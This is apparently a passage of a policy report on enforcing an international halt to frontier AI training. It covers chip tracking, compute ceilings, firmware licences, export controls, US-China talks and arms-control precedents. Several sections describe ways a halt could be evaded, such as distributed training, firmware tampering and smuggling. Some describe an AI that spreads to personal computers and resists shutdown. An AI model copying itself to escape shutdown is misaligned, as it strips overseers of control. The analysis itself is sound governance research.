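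He also surveyed 40 laws and other official instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when a system may restart. In the Fable case, for example, Anthropic got its model back after it fixed a specific weakness, but no published rule had specified in advance what would be enough.

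Perez would require companies to keep a working way to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it. Perez would also give governments emergency authority over the infrastructure agents run on, so an official could order a data centre to cut off an agent even if its developer was slow or unwilling to act. If an agent were spread across several companies' computers, officials would have to send that order to all of them, possibly in several countries.

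## Enforcing a halt through chips and treaties

A government can stop a company or a data centre in its own territory, but a halt has to bind developers everywhere. Most detailed plans for a halt would restrict the advanced chips used to train AI, which officials can count, seal or confiscate. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but anyone can copy data and algorithms, and people can move abroad or work in secret.

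In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 high-end chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. A few factories make virtually all high-end chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the machines that print the finest chip patterns.

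Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A few chips can run a frontier model, and the weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Finished models are therefore much harder to control than training runs, so the plans concentrate on preventing training.

### From finding the chips to punishing violations

Two reviews describe the technology that a halt would need. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the readiness of 35 measures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for a "Compute Pause Button". Barnett, Scher and Abecassis all work at MIRI, and one member of the second team belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, so both reviews come partly from people who want a halt to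 be possible.

**Locating the chips.** Manufacturers record what they sell and to whom, and inspectors can compare those records with the chips they find in data centres. Under Barnett's plan, governments would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres. New chips could also report their location, and timing a signal is one way to check it. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away.

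**Setting a limit.** Governments would then ban training runs above a certain amount of compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 operations as a possible first ceiling, and 10^20 operations a second as the speed at which a cluster would get closer scrutiny. Such a cluster could reach the ceiling in about 28 hours at full speed, so monthly inspections could easily miss a banned run. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a compute limit to one based on dangerous capabilities because officials can apply it before a model exists, and because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. Inspectors could also check compliance by monitoring the chips, whereas a limit based on perplexity would require access to the model.

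To verify what chips are doing, inspectors have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so measurements taken outside the chips may be enough to tell the two apart. Regulators could also license each chip for a fixed number of operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would use up a licence for 10^21 operations in about 12 days, then stop until its owner got a new one. This works without an internet connection, and Al Ramiah and colleagues think manufacturers could add it to existing chips within about a year by updating their firmware (built-in software). A well-equipped owner might be able to alter the firmware or forge licences.

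A developer could also split a banned run into many smaller ones, each below the limit. A proposed device called a flexHEG is meant to prevent this by sealing the chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that monitors its work. The second processor attaches a record to each intermediate result of how much computation went into it. Adding up these records, starting from the random initial weights, gives the total compute used to produce the finished weights. The device needs several more years of research.

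**Restricting research.** Better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs, so a fixed compute limit gradually stops working. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research into general AI capabilities. Officials could track leading researchers and regularly interview them about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited them for a secret project might be noticed. Interviews would achieve much less if AI systems were doing the research.

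Officials can respond to violations within their own country by seizing illegal chips or fining a data centre. For violations by another state, Barnett suggests diplomatic and economic pressure and, in extreme cases, military force. He argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also be worried enough to enforce the rules abroad. That seems optimistic if the violator has nuclear weapons or the evidence is ambiguous.

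The table sorts the main measures by readiness, using grades from Barnett and colleagues and, for firmware licences and sealed chips, estimates from Al Ramiah and colleagues.

| Step | The technology exists | Needs substantial engineering | Needs research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the chips | Shipment records, data-centre inspections | Moving chips into registered data centres | Secure location tracking in the chips |
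| Set a limit | A ceiling on training compute | Thresholds based on capability | A method for lowering the ceiling as algorithms improve |
| Verify workloads | Controls and inspectors at data centres | Licences enforced by firmware | Sealed chips that count operations |
| Restrict research | Keeping track of key researchers | Defining the banned research and monitoring for it | AI auditors that protect companies' secrets |
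| Limit the spread of models | Restrictions on publishing weights | Protecting weights from theft | Models that run only on approved chips |
| Respond to violations | Shutting down chip factories | Controlling factory equipment and materials | Stopping an AI that has spread to personal computers |

Barnett and colleagues call their grades preliminary. A measure in the first column has no technical obstacle, but governments may still be unwilling to use it.

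Chip location tracking has advanced since 2025. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, opposed a bill that would require tracking, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could track chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that Nvidia said on 30 November it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking technology.

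This suggests tracking can already make ordinary smuggling harder. A treaty would require more, because the chips' owner might be a government with its own engineers. Barnett wants future chips to stop working unless their location can be securely verified.

Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler plan, which is to stop making new AI chips. Rival states could use satellite images and electricity use to check that a factory had closed, without inspecting any company's work. In 2025 they cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so they thought an early stop might delay dangerous AI by decades. Developers have since trained much stronger models, and a production ban now would leave them with the chips they already have. It would limit how much larger future training runs could get, but it wouldn't prevent another run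 of the present size.

### How falling compute needs weaken a limit

Suppose a model with a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today, and governments leave clusters of up to 750 advanced chips unmonitored. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. A 750-chip cluster would need more than ten years to train the model. The table shows how that time changes after three years, for different rates of improvement in training methods.

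| Annual fall in compute needed | Operations needed after three years | Training time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10.6 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 143 days |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 18 days |
| Tenfold | 10^23 | 4 days |
| Sixtyfold | 4.6 × 10^20 | 26 minutes |

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. Ho and colleagues estimated that it halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall a year, close to the lower end of that range. The higher estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year. If the compute needed fell sixtyfold a year, then after three years one chip could train the model in about two weeks.

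Regulators could allow for this by setting the limit well below the danger level. A limit ten times lower would last about two years if compute efficiency improved threefold a year, 15 months at sixfold and less than seven months at sixtyfold. Regulators could then lower it again, but each reduction would bring more clusters under inspection and ban more harmless research. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using a broad set of capability tests and lowering the limit if a new model matches an older one's scores with less compute.

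Efficiency may improve more slowly after a halt begins than it has in the past. Developers often need experiments on large clusters to find better methods, and a halt would prevent many of those experiments. Work cited by Cunningham and colleagues also found that efficiency had improved faster for large models than for small ones, so someone with 750 chips might not get the whole gain.

Advances in distributed training (training one model on chips in several places) could let people combine clusters that are each too small to need monitoring. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which developers trained models about as well with roughly a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. Barnett says possible responses include limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Both would make the system more intrusive,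 and a skilled group might still hide its traffic.

### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments should prepare for a halt even if they don't yet think one is justified. He lists 15 developments that could make a halt harder or impossible and judges whether anyone could reverse each one.

| How easily it could be reversed | Developments |
|---|---|
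| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods that need little training compute; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing such a model; releasing AI that can survive and spread without people |
| Difficult | Chips spread too widely to find; untracked chip production; distributed training; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; a war between the United States and China, or power shared among more countries |
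| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; lack of deterrence |

The political obstacles are mostly easier to reverse than the technical ones. A disaster could persuade presidents to accept inspections within weeks, but it wouldn't make training expensive again or bring scattered chips back to a few data centres. Governments that wait for public opinion to change may therefore lose the ability to enforce a halt.

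Barnett also thinks nobody would recognise the last chance beforehand, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. He wants governments to act early by finding existing chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, developing monitors, requiring developers to report capabilities, and talking to rival states. None of this would stop a training run, and people who oppose a halt could support it as insurance.

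Barnett's plan would let companies keep running today's models, because he considers them not catastrophically dangerous. But he also defines a model as dangerous if it can substantially help develop another dangerous one. In an October investigation, METR attributed most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to AI. If that kind of help could lead to a catastrophic model, governments might already need to monitor inference as well as training.

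### What a halt cannot undo

Even under a halt, developers cannot recall weights they have already published, and people who have those weights can train the model further to remove its safeguards. Researchers are looking for ways to make models resist such training, but Barnett and colleagues gave this work their lowest grade for readiness.

The time available for a halt therefore depends on how far published models lag behind the frontier. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading Chinese models are seven months behind the leading American ones. This is a rough guide to the lag because several of China's strongest developers publish their weights, although the estimate compares countries rather than published and unpublished models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it rates Critical for hacking, in September 2026. If the seven-month lag holds for hacking, someone could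 publish a comparable model around April 2027. A halt that took effect before then might prevent that.

A private model causes a similar problem if another state learns that it exists. Developers save many copies of the weights during training, on many different chips, and someone can carry a copy out of the building on one drive. The developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A treaty signed after someone had trained a catastrophically dangerous model would therefore have to cover the small clusters that could run it, which are much harder to find than the clusters used to train it.

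An AI that could copy itself between computers would be even harder to stop. Barnett and colleagues think authorities could fairly easily shut down a system confined to data centres, but they aren't sure anyone could shut down one that had spread to personal computers. A RAND report they cite discusses disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or trying to shut down the internet. Either could harm millions of people, and Barnett and colleagues say even these measures might fail.

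### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Barnett thinks the United States and China could establish a halt together because they lead AI development and could each bring in their allies. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. They describe nearly the same things, an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but the Americans call the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI.

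Before Presidents Trump and Xi met in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that after the meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

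Neither government has agreed to limit training or to let the other inspect its data centres. The incident channel could still be useful, for example if one country's agents attacked computers in the other and both governments needed to know whether the attack was deliberate. The United States and the Soviet Union also started with a hotline, in 1963, and signed their first limits on long-range missiles nine years later, a delay that most people who want a halt would consider far too long.

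### Export controls as a trial run

American export controls already use some of the methods a halt would require, although they are meant to keep the United States ahead of China. They have changed often. In January 2026, the Commerce Department switched from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for applications to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 (Federal Register (2026)).

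In November the department restricted Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, Russia or certain other countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres must find out who ultimately owns their customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report on their shipments.

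Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three more measures to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced chips. The AI Overwatch Act would make it harder for a president to loosen the controls, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

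In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) found weaknesses in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill allows "periodic" audits as one way of checking chips but doesn't require surprise visits, so an owner could move smuggled chips out before the inspectors arrived. It also gives the government up to a year to require any security mechanism. Rehman isn't a lawyer, but the point about surprise visits is sound.

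Smugglers have got round the existing export controls. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes an alleged scheme to send China servers worth $2.5 billion through intermediaries. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300 chips, which are more advanced than the H200, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. The $2.5 billion is less than 3% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a single quarter, but if a chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, it would buy 50,000 chips, which could be enough for a frontier training run. Export controls can still slow a country down despite smuggling on this scale, but a halt could fail because of it.

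The controls may also make a treaty harder to reach. China has threatened countermeasures against the November rule and is building its own chip industry. Bessent thinks that industry is probably many years behind, and points out that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. If China's industry catches up, inspectors will have another set of factories to monitor. Barnett supports controls on chipmaking equipment because they keep production in fewer places. The effect of controls on chips alone is less certain, because they keep advanced chips out of China but give Chinese companies more reason to make their own.

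### What arms control suggests

Barnett's main precedent is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed invasive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Al Ramiah and colleagues also cite the agencies that inspect nuclear materials and chemical weapons. These cases show that rivals can accept foreign inspectors when both fear the alternative. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

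Chips are harder to regulate than missiles. Data centres earn money every hour and hold the secrets of companies and armed forces, so governments and companies will be more reluctant to let inspectors in. A single secret training run could also matter a great deal if it produced a much stronger model, whereas hiding a few extra missiles did little to change the balance between countries that each had thousands. An AI treaty would therefore need to detect smaller violations than nuclear treaties did.

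Chips have some advantages too. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Chips also wear out and fall behind newer ones, so a stockpile loses value. A country that began with 50,000 hidden chips and couldn't get more would see its position weaken every year, unless better algorithms made up for the loss.

### Power and lost benefits

Authorities enforcing a halt could inspect private data centres, track researchers' movements and decide which companies may train a model. Barnett and colleagues accept that this would significantly expand international authority over AI, but argue that governments would need much more invasive powers if they waited until dangerous models were in use. They also warn that whoever controls advanced AI might use it to gain extreme power. Their argument for acting early is persuasive only to someone who already believes that dangerous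 models are likely.

Good design could reduce the danger of abuse. Al Ramiah and colleagues want the plans for monitoring hardware to be public so that every side can check the hardware for hidden controls. They also suggest encrypting new models so that several parties have to approve a release, which would prevent one government from using the system to favour its own companies. Neither idea would protect researchers from a government that used the tracking system to watch its critics.

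A halt would also delay any good that future models might do, as Barnett and colleagues admit. They reply that people could keep the benefits of existing models and of narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. The mathematical proofs of 2026 partly support this reply, because users found that models already on sale could do more than anyone had realised. But no one knows how many medical discoveries would have to wait for a stronger model, and some patients who might have lived would die in the meantime.

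A halt would require a much greater sacrifice if rival states couldn't trust the monitors to tell training from inference. Barnett's last resort in that case is to switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it, so people would also lose the use of many existing models.
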